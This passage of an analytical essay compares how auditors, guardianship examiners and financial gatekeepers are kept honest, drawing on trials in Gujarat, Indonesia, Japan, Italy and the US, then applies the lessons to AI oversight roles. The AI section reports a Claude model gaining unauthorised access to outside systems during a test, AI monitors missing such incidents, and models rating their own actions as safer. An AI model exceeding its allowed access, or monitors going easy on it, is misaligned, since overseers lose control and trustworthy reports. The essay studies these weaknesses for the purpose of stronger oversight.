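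- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure one in five of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

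Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured some of the plants under the old rules. Their auditors did not know this would happen. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit in the auditors' reports and in the re-checks.

| Plants | Auditors' reports | Re-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

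The new rules eliminated about four fifths of the false passes. Under the old rules, many auditors seem to have invented their figures. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Only 19 percent of the re-checks fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit. Someone inventing a reading has reason to put it slightly under the limit, where it passes without looking too good.

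In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was less likely to report a pass at a plant under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors joining the scheme.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. For organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharge without further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre and the limit was 30, so a factory could improve a great deal and still break the law. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Air pollution barely changed.

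Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for them. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10 percent of the regulator's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. When a plant's reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent were. The size of the reduction depends on a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

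### Which part worked?

Every plant under the new rules got all four parts of the package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. The 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately with any precision.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay does little without checks, as the deterrence formula also implies. Re-checks do little if the factory can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring him again, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The condition for preventing bribes in the theory section leads to a similar conclusion. Re-checks on one file in five, with no other safeguard, deter a false report only if exposure would cost the auditor at least four times what the factory would lose from an honest report. Random assignment helps because the factory can no longer reward him with future business and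 would have to find some other bribe.

The trial offers some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution under those rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But that timing was not randomised, and something else may have changed that winter. Some auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that a re-check could happen there too.

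A court with money for only one of the four changes would therefore not know which to choose, or whether re-checking one file in twenty would work as well as re-checking one in five. Italy later began assigning its municipal auditors at random, which provides separate evidence on that change. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

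### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes in full the Indonesian road experiment mentioned in the theory section, which compared official audits with monitoring by the people who were supposed to benefit. The trial covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant averaging about $8,900. In each village, an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for the money at public meetings.

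Olken measured theft by independently estimating what each finished road had cost to build. Engineers dug ten holes at random points in the road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the team had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken counted the difference between this estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals any, so he also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

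In about half the villages, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would audit them, while in the rest an audit remained unlikely. Guaranteeing an audit cut missing spending from 27.7 percent to 19.2 percent. For the road alone, that result is borderline statistically significant, and one version of the analysis gives a drop of only 4.8 points. When Olken includes the culverts and retaining walls, the drop is about 9 points in every version.

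Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered. Audits also had more effect where the village head would face an election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there would fall to about 6 percent. Auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so a head seeking re-election had more to lose, which corresponds to a larger V in the deterrence formula.

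J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, notes that many considered the audit agency itself corrupt. But Olken's team found more money missing in the villages where the agency's auditors found more paperwork faults, so the auditors were doing at least some of their job. Olken estimates that each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

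The audits also seem to have led some officials to favour their relatives. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely. About 30 percent of households overall got such work. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs, so officials who could no longer bill for materials they hadn't bought may have hired relatives instead. Alternatively, officials who now wanted a good road may have hired relatives because they were more reliable workers. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but he calls his evidence suggestive.

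### When villagers do the monitoring

Olken also tried to get more villagers to the meetings where project teams explained their spending. Javanese villagers rarely attend a meeting without a written invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. In about two thirds of the villages, the researchers distributed several hundred invitations before each meeting. Half of those villages also received anonymous comment forms, and an enumerator read out a summary of the answers.

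Attendance rose by about 40 percent in the villages that received only invitations, but missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Missing wages fell by more, 14 to 22 points, while missing materials did not fall. Workers had a personal reason to object if the team billed for labour they had given free. Missing gravel hurt everyone a little, so few people had a strong reason to complain.

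The comment forms reduced missing spending only when the researchers sent them home with schoolchildren, and the reduction was about 5 to 9 percentage points. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending did not fall, but the comments were more favourable, apparently because the heads had given the forms to people who liked the project.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data. They found that the invitations and forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages where an audit was not certain, but that the effect vanished where it was. They argue that people stop watching when they think an official is doing it. If so, adding an audit where relatives already keep watch could bring a smaller gain than the audit would on its own. The finding depends on splitting the villages into smaller groups, so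 it is less secure than Olken's main result.

### What carries over to guardianship

Both trials relied on a second measurement, which an engineer can take by sampling the same chimney ten days later or digging a hole in the road. An outsider can check parts of a conservator's work in the same way, so re-checking reports and paying for accuracy could work for bank balances, missing income and payments recorded to a roofer who never received them.

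Two careful people can, however, disagree about whether Dale spent the money in Lorna's best interest, for example if they disagree about whether she should stay at home with paid aides or move to a nursing home. Paying examiners for agreeing with a re-checker could even make reviews worse. Suppose that 10 of 100 care plans are bad, and that a conscientious re-checker flags 6 of those 10 and 5 of the 90 good ones. An examiner who approves all 100 plans unread will agree with the re-checker 89 times. An examiner who reads every plan and is exactly as good a judge as the re-checker will agree only about 86 times, and so will earn less.

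The court could pay extra for flags that the re-checker confirms, but to set the bonus it would need to know roughly how many plans are bad. It would also still be measuring whether reviewers agree, and they may all make the same mistake, such as habitually approving nursing homes.

The rise in jobs for officials' relatives is therefore a serious warning for courts. Audits that compare accountings with bank statements make it harder to write secret checks, but they do not stop a conservator from hiring her own company at a plausible price, as Murphy did in New York, or her husband's, as Friend did in California. If stricter audits lead dishonest conservators to do this instead, measured losses will fall by more than actual losses. A court that tightens its audits would also have to check payments to relatives and related businesses.

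The Gujarat auditors also differed from most court examiners because the factories they audited had hired them, whereas conservators don't usually choose their examiners. The trial applies more directly to an accountant a trustee hires to review the trust's books, and to a lesser extent to a licensing agency that depends on its licensees' fees. A court examiner is more likely to face pressure from a judge who wants to close files or a conservator she sees every month. Random assignment might weaken those relationships, but the trial did not test that.

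Better reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial, so factories had reason to fear an honest audit. Minnesota's judges, by contrast, acted on only about one in five of the Level 4 cases that researchers followed. Honest auditors also can't help when no report is filed. Roughly three in ten Gujarat plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not significantly change that.

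Lorna could not attend a meeting and ask about her own money, as the Javanese workers did about their wages. Relatives can do this for her, though an heir has mixed motives. Courts that survey protected people could also repeat the mistake made with the comment forms, because if Dale hands Lorna the questionnaire and helps her fill it in, her answers will probably favour him.

A trial with conservators is feasible. Minnesota audits only some of its later accountings, so a lottery could decide which conservators face more frequent audits without auditing the others any less. At the end, auditors would need to check a random sample from both groups equally thoroughly, as the Gujarat researchers did. Otherwise they would find more theft in one group simply because they had looked harder there.

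The number of conservatorships a trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. If 8 percent of accountings were at Level 4 and more audits halved that share, about 550 conservatorships in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If theft fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, the trial would need about 2,300 in each group, and the two groups together would include most of the conservatorships in the state.

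## What happened when the rules changed

Japan, Italy and many US states have changed how they protect money that one person manages for another, and figures are available from before and after each change. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because something else usually changed at the same time, but they are the best evidence available on some safeguards, including one that prevents a guardian from holding most of the money.

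### Japan's locked accounts

In Japan, family courts appoint guardians for adults who cannot manage their affairs, and curators or assistants, who have narrower powers, for people who need less help. The country's Supreme Court counts the misconduct cases that family courts report for all of these appointees, as well as for guardians of children and the supervisors whom courts appoint to watch guardians. Reported cases rose until 2014 and then fell sharply, according to a chart in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *成年後見制度の現状* (2026), a status report on adult guardianship. The figures for professionals, such as lawyers, come from the Supreme Court's *後見人等による不正事例*.

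| Year | Reported cases | Loss (¥ million) | Cases involving professionals | Professionals' share of loss (¥ million) | People with a locked trust or deposit, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 831 | 5,670 | 22 | 560 | 3,405 |
| 2015 | 521 | 2,970 | 37 | 110 | 10,008 |
| 2016 | 502 | 2,600 | 30 | 90 | 16,971 |
| 2017 | 294 | 1,440 | 11 | 50 | 21,523 |
| 2018 | 250 | 1,130 | 18 | 50 | 24,955 |
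| 2019 | 201 | 1,120 | 32 | 200 | 28,078 |
| 2020 | 185 | 790 | 30 | 150 | 30,796 |
| 2021 | 169 | 530 | 9 | 70 | 33,728 |
| 2022 | 191 | 750 | 20 | 210 | 36,549 |
| 2023 | 184 | 700 | 29 | 270 | 39,289 |
| 2024 | 188 | 790 | 27 | 150 | 42,125 |
| 2025 | 178 | 790 | 26 | 160 | 44,745 |

Between 2014 and 2025, cases fell by 79 percent and yearly losses fell by 86 percent, from about $38 million to about $5 million at 150 yen to the dollar. The entire drop in cases was among non-professionals, most of them presumably relatives, whose cases fell from 809 to 152. Professionals' cases rose from 22 to 26. Losses in professionals' cases vary widely from year to year because there are so few cases. They averaged about ¥25 million per case in 2014 and about ¥6 million in 2025.

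The last column of the table counts people whose savings are in a locked account, which keeps most of the money out of the guardian's direct control. The Supreme Court's *後見制度支援信託等の利用状況等について* (2026) describes how this works. Since February 2012, a guardian has been able to put the person's savings into a trust at a trust bank, keeping only enough for everyday spending in an ordinary account. The bank transfers a fixed sum to that account at regular intervals. To withdraw more or cancel the trust, the guardian needs a written instruction from the family court. Some banks now offer an ordinary deposit account that works the same way.

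Suppose a court had Dale lock up $220,000 of Lorna's $240,000. In the deterrence formula, with a one in ten chance of punishment, Dale would need to have $2.16 million at stake to be deterred from taking all $240,000, but only $180,000 to be deterred from taking the $20,000 still within reach. The lock reduces the penalty needed without raising the chance of catching him, and it protects the $220,000 even if he is too desperate or too poor for a penalty to matter.

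It also gives the court much less to check. In 2025 the family courts issued 708 instructions to release money, although more than 44,000 people had opened a locked account by then (some have since died). Two thirds were for between ¥1 million and ¥5 million. Courts issued 35 percent of the instructions by the next day and 82.5 percent within a week. A dishonest guardian could still invent a reason, such as building repairs, which accounted for 88 instructions, or the guardian's own fees, which accounted for 108. The published figures cover only issued instructions, so they don't show how often judges refused.

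### Did the locks cause the fall?

A newsletter on guardianship practice from the Osaka Family Court, *後見センターだより* (2023), credits the fall to the growing use of these accounts and to stricter supervision through yearly reports. The locked accounts cannot explain the first and largest drop, from 831 cases in 2014 to 521 in 2015. Each case is counted in the year the family court finished dealing with it, so most of the 2015 cases probably concern money taken in 2014 or earlier. Only 3,405 people had a locked trust by the end of 2014. For the trusts to have prevented 310 cases, each of these people would have had to face a 9 percent chance of theft that year without one. If Japan had about 200,000 guardianships at the time, the average chance of a reported case was about 0.4 percent. Courts presumably chose larger estates for the trusts, but their risk is unlikely to have been more than twenty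 times the average.

The later falls are more consistent with an effect from the trusts. A total of 13,566 people got a trust in 2015 and 2016, and nearly four fifths of them were already under guardianship when the court considered it. Reported cases then fell from 502 to 294 in 2017, about when we would expect to see an effect if it took a year or two to appear. The average loss per case also fell, from ¥6.8 million in 2014 to ¥4.5 million in 2018, as we would expect if guardians had access to less money.

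Stricter yearly reporting may explain the early drop, partly by making the peak look worse than it was. A court that starts demanding reports from guardians who have not filed properly for years will find several years of theft at once. Cases then fall when the backlog clears, even if guardians steal as often as before. The Minnesota auditors' first full checks may have inflated their early figures in a similar way.

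Changes in who serves as guardian must also have contributed, because relatives made up only 16.4 percent of new appointments in 2025. But they can't account for the whole 81 percent fall in relatives' cases. If relatives held 16.4 percent of all guardianships in 2025, they held about 42,000. They would need to have held about 224,000 in 2014 for their shrinking number alone to explain the fall. That is almost as many as all guardianships in 2020, and the total was lower in 2014. The 2025 number is probably above 42,000, because relatives appointed years ago are still serving, which makes the explanation even less plausible. Halving the number of relatives would, on its own, have reduced their cases from 809 to about 405.

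Reported misconduct cases fell from about 80 per 100,000 people under guardianship in 2020 to 68 in 2025, without adjusting for the children included in the case count. The number of people under guardianship grew from 232,287 to 259,901 over the same period, so the fall is not due to fewer people being under guardianship.

The evidence on supervisors is thinner. A family court can appoint one, often a lawyer, when an estate is large or complicated, when the guardian's interests conflict with the protected person's, or when a relative needs professional support. The court may pay the supervisor from the protected person's money. Courts appointed 1,974 supervisors in 2020 and 2,108 in 2025. Neither appointments nor misconduct cases changed much in that period, so the figures are weak evidence on whether supervisors contributed to the earlier fall.

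Since 2019 the number of people who have used a locked account has risen by 59 percent, while reported misconduct cases have fallen by only 11 percent. Perhaps the remaining thefts come from small estates or from the everyday account, which the lock doesn't protect. People with a curator or an assistant also couldn't use locked accounts until October 2025. Or the locks may never have mattered as much as the Osaka newsletter suggests. The Supreme Court could settle much of this by publishing misconduct cases separately for estates with and without a lock, and by comparing courts that adopted the trusts early with those that adopted them late.

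The locks probably prevented a good deal of theft from about 2016 onwards, but they seem to have been one cause among several, and not the main cause of the first drop. The count includes only thefts that a court discovered, so the size of the fall is uncertain. It also leaves out theft by people who never become guardians. The ministry's report estimates that about 4.7 million older people in Japan had dementia in 2025, eighteen times the number of people of all ages under guardianship. A son who dislikes locked trusts can keep using his mother's bank card without becoming her guardian, and his withdrawals will not appear in the count.

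### The new guardianship law

The series may soon become harder to interpret. On 17 June 2026 Japan's parliament enacted an overhaul of the guardianship system, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*. The law abolishes full guardianship and curatorship, according to the Ministry of Justice's summary, *民法等の一部を改正する法律* (2026). Courts will instead appoint an assistant with authority only over the matters where the person needs one. The arrangement can end when the need does, whereas under the old law it lasted until the person recovered capacity. The guardianship changes must take effect within two and a half years of promulgation, by about the end of 2028.

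The law also makes it easier to replace a bad appointee. At present a court can dismiss a guardian only for the guardian's own faults, such as embezzlement or gross misconduct. The Ministry of Justice's *改正後の補助人の解任事由及び報酬* (2026) describes a new ground, which applies when the person's interests specially require a change. A court could use it to dismiss an assistant who never meets the person, without proof of dishonesty. Judges would need less evidence, but the change does not address a shortage of replacements.

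An assistant with narrow powers can reach less money, which also limits how much can be stolen. But the locked trusts are available only for full guardianships and for children, so banks and courts will have to adapt them. Nine credit unions in Shizuoka prefecture began offering a locked deposit for people with a curator or assistant in October 2025, according to the Supreme Court's *裁判所における取組の状況等について* (2025). The deposit comes with two small accounts, one for the curator or assistant and one that the person can use freely.

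### Auditors drawn by lot in Italy

A locked account limits what a dishonest fiduciary can take, but it does nothing about a monitor who prefers not to look. Until 2011, Italian mayors chose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets, and could reappoint them. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* describes this as a "quasi-patronage" system. A reform that year replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw.

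*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses the reform's gradual rollout to estimate its effect. The reform was part of an austerity package that also changed other rules, so comparing town budgets before and after 2011 would not separate its effect from theirs. The other measures took effect in every town at once, but a town received a randomly drawn auditor only when its current auditor's term ran out. For a few years, some towns had a drawn auditor while others still had one the mayor had picked.

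Suppose one town's auditor's term ended in 2012 and another's in 2014. Between those dates, the first town's surplus rises by €30 per resident and the second's by €20. Austerity affected both towns, so Vannutelli's difference-in-differences method attributes only the €10 difference to the draw. The draw was random, but the date each town started using it was not, so the method assumes that the two surpluses would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is fairly plausible, because most of these dates depended on terms that had begun before the reform. The assumption would fail if, for example, mayors who expected the reform had rushed to renew a friendly auditor and also ran their towns differently.

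Vannutelli found that the random draw broke the connections between auditors and mayors. Towns with drawn auditors then increased their net surpluses and repaid more debt, and the improvement lasted. The effects were larger where the risk of capture had been highest before the reform, which supports the causal claim because few other explanations would predict larger gains there. Gujarat combined random assignment with higher pay and re-checks, so the Italian study comes closer to isolating the effect of assignment.

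However, the outcome measured was towns' finances, not theft, and most of the improvement came from a large increase in what towns could raise in taxes. Vannutelli says the larger surpluses and debt repayments matched the national government's objectives, but residents who paid more tax may have disagreed. A court overseeing guardianships would also have to decide whether it wanted its examiners to protect the estate or to make sure the person was living well. The austerity rules may also have given independent auditors more to enforce than in ordinary years, in which case the effect would be smaller elsewhere.

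The effects also increased with the auditor's expertise. Vannutelli suggests that there may be a trade-off between bias and information, since a mayor can pick an auditor who knows the town well, while a draw can send one who knows little about it. This is a reason for courts to set a high standard for examiners before drawing among them. A draw is also impossible where one examiner handles every conservatorship in the county.

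### Letting brokers stop a payment

When Dale withdraws Lorna's savings, a bank or brokerage has to pay out the money, so its staff could act before any court does. The *2016 Model Act*, a template for state laws, lets financial professionals contact someone the customer trusts and delay a payment that looks like exploitation, but offers them no reward for doing so. States adopted these provisions in different years, and *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) uses the same kind of comparison, between places that had changed and places that had not yet done so. After the change, financial professionals filed fewer reports of elder abuse with the US Treasury, and financial crimes against older people in FBI data fell too. The effect was stronger for high-value crimes and where older people were isolated. Bole (2025), writing for Boston College,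 where Yi teaches, says that reports fell significantly in the 30 states that had such laws, but not in the others.

The size of the effect is much less clear than its direction. The first version, *Deputization* (2020), reports a 4 to 6 percent decrease in suspected cases and a 4.5 percent drop in personal bankruptcies. Another draft with the same title puts the decrease in cases at 6 to 9 percent. In a draft under the later title, the average county has 0.3 fewer cases a month by the second year and 0.6 fewer by the fourth, or 7 and 15 percent of a standard deviation. *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary from Rice Business, where Carlin and Umar work, says the laws "cut elder financial abuse by 15%."

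That summary may have confused a percentage of the standard deviation with a percentage of the average. The standard deviation measures how widely counties differ from one another. If 0.6 cases is 15 percent of it, the standard deviation is 4 cases a month, and the laws cut cases by 15 percent only if the average county also had 4. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted 62,014 reports nationally in 2020, or about 1.7 a month for each of roughly 3,100 counties. A drop of 0.6 from that average would be more than a third. The study may cover different counties and years, so this estimate doesn't correct the 15 percent figure, but it shows that the published numbers don't support a single percentage.

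A bigger difficulty is that the law changed the powers of the same people who file the reports. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases of abuse and firms report 50. After the law passes, a broker who sees a suspicious withdrawal may delay it and call the customer's daughter, then feel no need to file a report. If firms now report 45 of 1,000 cases, reports have fallen by a tenth and abuse hasn't changed. Reports could also rise while abuse falls, for example if the law makes staff more alert and firms report 54 of 900 cases.

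The FBI data help because brokers don't compile them. They still depend on somebody telling the police, and a daughter who has just had her mother's money returned may not bother, though in that case the law has prevented the loss, as intended. The fall in bankruptcies would be the most useful check, because courts record bankruptcies whether or not anyone recognises abuse, but bankruptcy has many other causes. Together, these measures make a real reduction in abuse more likely than not. Rice Business also reports that advisers used the new power without a rise in misuse or complaints.

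Other rules were changing at the same time. A 2018 rule from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, lets firms hold a suspicious payment for up to 15 days, or longer if a regulator or court extends the hold (Rininger, 2023). Another FINRA rule requires firms to offer customers over 65 the chance to name a trusted contact. These rules apply in every state, so they probably narrowed the gap between states with and without the new laws, making the laws look weaker than they are. This may be why one of the *Deputization* drafts found that existing safeguards reduced the benefit, and that investment advisers might be more effective than brokers. A state that passes such a law may also be hiring more investigators or running a publicity campaign, and the effects of those measures would be counted as the law's.

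None of these results is specific to fiduciaries, and the laws probably help least against fiduciaries. A stranger who persuades Lorna to send $30,000 to a new account gives a broker an obvious reason to pause. Dale can present a power of attorney, say the money is for a new roof, and collect it. The broker can call Lorna's trusted contact, but that may be Dale. A Japanese trust bank cannot release the money without a court's instruction, so it does not have to judge whether his story is true.

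## AI oversight roles and the pressures on them

Few of the people and programs that check AI have backing as strong as the court order behind a Japanese locked account. The table lists the five kinds of monitor now in use and shows how much each depends on the party it checks.

| Monitor | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Where its information comes from | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
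| Human reviewer required by EU law | The organisation using the AI system | The same organisation | The system's output and its maker's instructions | A single decision, or the system while it runs |
| AI monitor | Usually the developer | The developer | Records the developer feeds it | An action, if the developer has connected it to a block |
| Safety staff and board | The company or its shareholders; at Anthropic, a trust picks most of the board | The company | Internal records and managers' reports | Staff: whatever managers allow; the board: almost anything |
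| Public regulator | A government | Taxpayers | Company documents, incident reports, its own tests | Sale or use of a system, within its legal powers |
| Outside evaluator | Usually invited by the developer | Donors, governments or clients | Mostly what the developer shares | Nothing directly |

A monitor that depends on the party it monitors is at risk of capture, but the dependence doesn't prove that capture has happened. Factories in Gujarat hired and paid their own auditors, which put the auditors at risk, but only re-measurement showed that many of their readings were false. Hardly anyone has checked AI oversight in this way, so most of the evidence below concerns the risk of capture rather than proven cases.

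### Human reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score loan applications. Under *Article 14* (European Commission, text as amended in July 2026), makers must design these systems so that a person can monitor them, interpret their output, override a decision, and halt them with a stop button or similar control.

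No company has to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

The organisation using the system, called the deployer, chooses the reviewers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Neither article limits a reviewer's caseload, protects her from dismissal, or requires anyone to test whether she catches errors. EU data protection law, by contrast, forbids a company to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job.

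Suppose a bank's system scores 400 loan applications a day and one reviewer checks them all in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 72 seconds for each. She may override any score, but if she overrides twenty a day and the queue grows, she has to explain the delay to a manager who bought the system to save time. If she approves every score, the log looks the same as it would if every score had been right.

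The Act recognises that people over-rely on computers, a tendency called automation bias, and requires makers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. That is a weak safeguard, since a court examiner can know that she trusts a familiar conservator too much and still not read his bank statements. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, a stricter rule requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But the same employer can choose both people, and governments may waive the rule for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

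A deployer that has reason to think a system poses a risk must suspend its use and inform the authorities. This duty falls on the reviewer's employer, not on the reviewer, who may be the only person to have noticed the risk.

### AI systems that check AI

Nobody can read every record that a large AI system produces, so developers use other AI systems to do it. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers two kinds of check on how people and AI agents use Claude inside the company. One kind can block an action before it happens, while the other examines the record afterwards and can only raise an alarm. The report also contains Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

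Such a search can fall short, as one by Anthropic did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search for such cases in about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The agents found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found the fourth incident in that set in August, while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator.

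Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring but not strong evidence, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

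A monitor built from the same model as the system it checks may also be lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compared how language models rated their own actions with how they rated the same content when nothing implied they had produced it. The models rated their own actions as safer and more correct, especially when they acted and gave the rating in the same conversational turn.

A developer's tests can miss this leniency because they usually use a fixed collection of actions that the model did not generate, and the bias is often much weaker on those. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 dangerous actions in such a collection but only 70 of 100 when it checks its own work, the developer will believe that it misses one in ten of its own dangerous actions when it misses three in ten.

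A model's leniency towards its own actions is closer to a conservator auditing her own accounting than to capture, because nobody offers the model anything for a good rating. The finding does not settle whether a model is also lenient towards a different model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied that question and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. If two models make the same mistakes, using one to check the other provides less of a second opinion than it appears to.

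### Safety staff, boards and Anthropic's trust

An alarm raised inside a company goes to its own employees. Safety staff see more than any outsider, but their salary and shares depend on the employer they may need to criticise. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from these terms. Becker and Stigler wanted enforcers to have something to forfeit so that they would stay honest. Under OpenAI's terms, the company being criticised decided who would forfeit shares, so the threat of forfeiture discouraged people from speaking out.

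A board can overrule managers, but shareholders usually elect it, and they generally want growth. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an exception. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and the trust's single share carries no right to profits.

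In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) names the four current trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty.

The trust can choose directors but has no vote on other matters, so it cannot itself halt the release of a model. It would first have to learn that something was wrong, probably from the company, and then appoint directors who would halt the release.

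Vacancies further weaken the trust's control of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a writer using the name loops (2026), describes the board in early October. The trust chose the directors for four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

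Two other features matter if the trust and the founders ever disagree. The trustees elect their own successors, which protects them from shareholders, but the agreement that governs the trust is not public. The trust's power has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg reports, but it can be amended. The seven founders together hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

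None of this shows that the company has captured its trustees. They have less financial reason to please it than California's fiduciary bureau has to please the licensees whose fees support it. But the people the trustees may need to restrain can apparently change the terms of that restraint with enough employee support.

### Public regulators

Taxpayers fund regulators, but much of what regulators know comes from the companies they oversee. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the makers of general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT's underlying models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this year's amendments to the Act enlarged the office's role. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company that refuses a request to restrict or withdraw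 one. Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission will use these powers against a large developer.

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. After a serious incident, a deployer must immediately inform first the system's maker and then the authorities.

The delay to the high-risk rules is not enough to show regulatory capture, though critics of the industry could see it that way. A company hoping for weaker rules would welcome the delay, but so would an honest official whose standards were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards, late preparations by national governments and a heavier burden on companies than expected. It also refers to consultations with stakeholders.

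Research on regulatory capture in AI has a similar limit. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping what officials regard as the problem, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic researchers, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. The study gives a good list of channels to investigate, but it records what experts believed and does not measure how often any channel changed a rule.

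In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it is better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. A conservator who drafted the county's audit rules would also attract suspicion, even if she knew more about accountings than the judge.

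But Congress has not passed the bill, so this is an attempt at influence rather than a captured regulator. Publicity also had an effect. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have the least formal power of the five roles, but there is the most evidence of how they behave under pressure. METR, a nonprofit that accepts donations, tests advanced AI models. Its published reviews describe what a developer let it see and how much control the developer had over its text.

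In October 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. It gave METR drafts of this argument, other internal material and interviews, and both organisations revised their texts during the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion. Exchanging drafts probably improved both documents, but it makes it harder for readers to know which objections disappeared before publication.

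METR (2026) was more critical in May 2026, finding that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review. METR published both versions with an appendix on how they differ, so readers can see what changed after the company responded.

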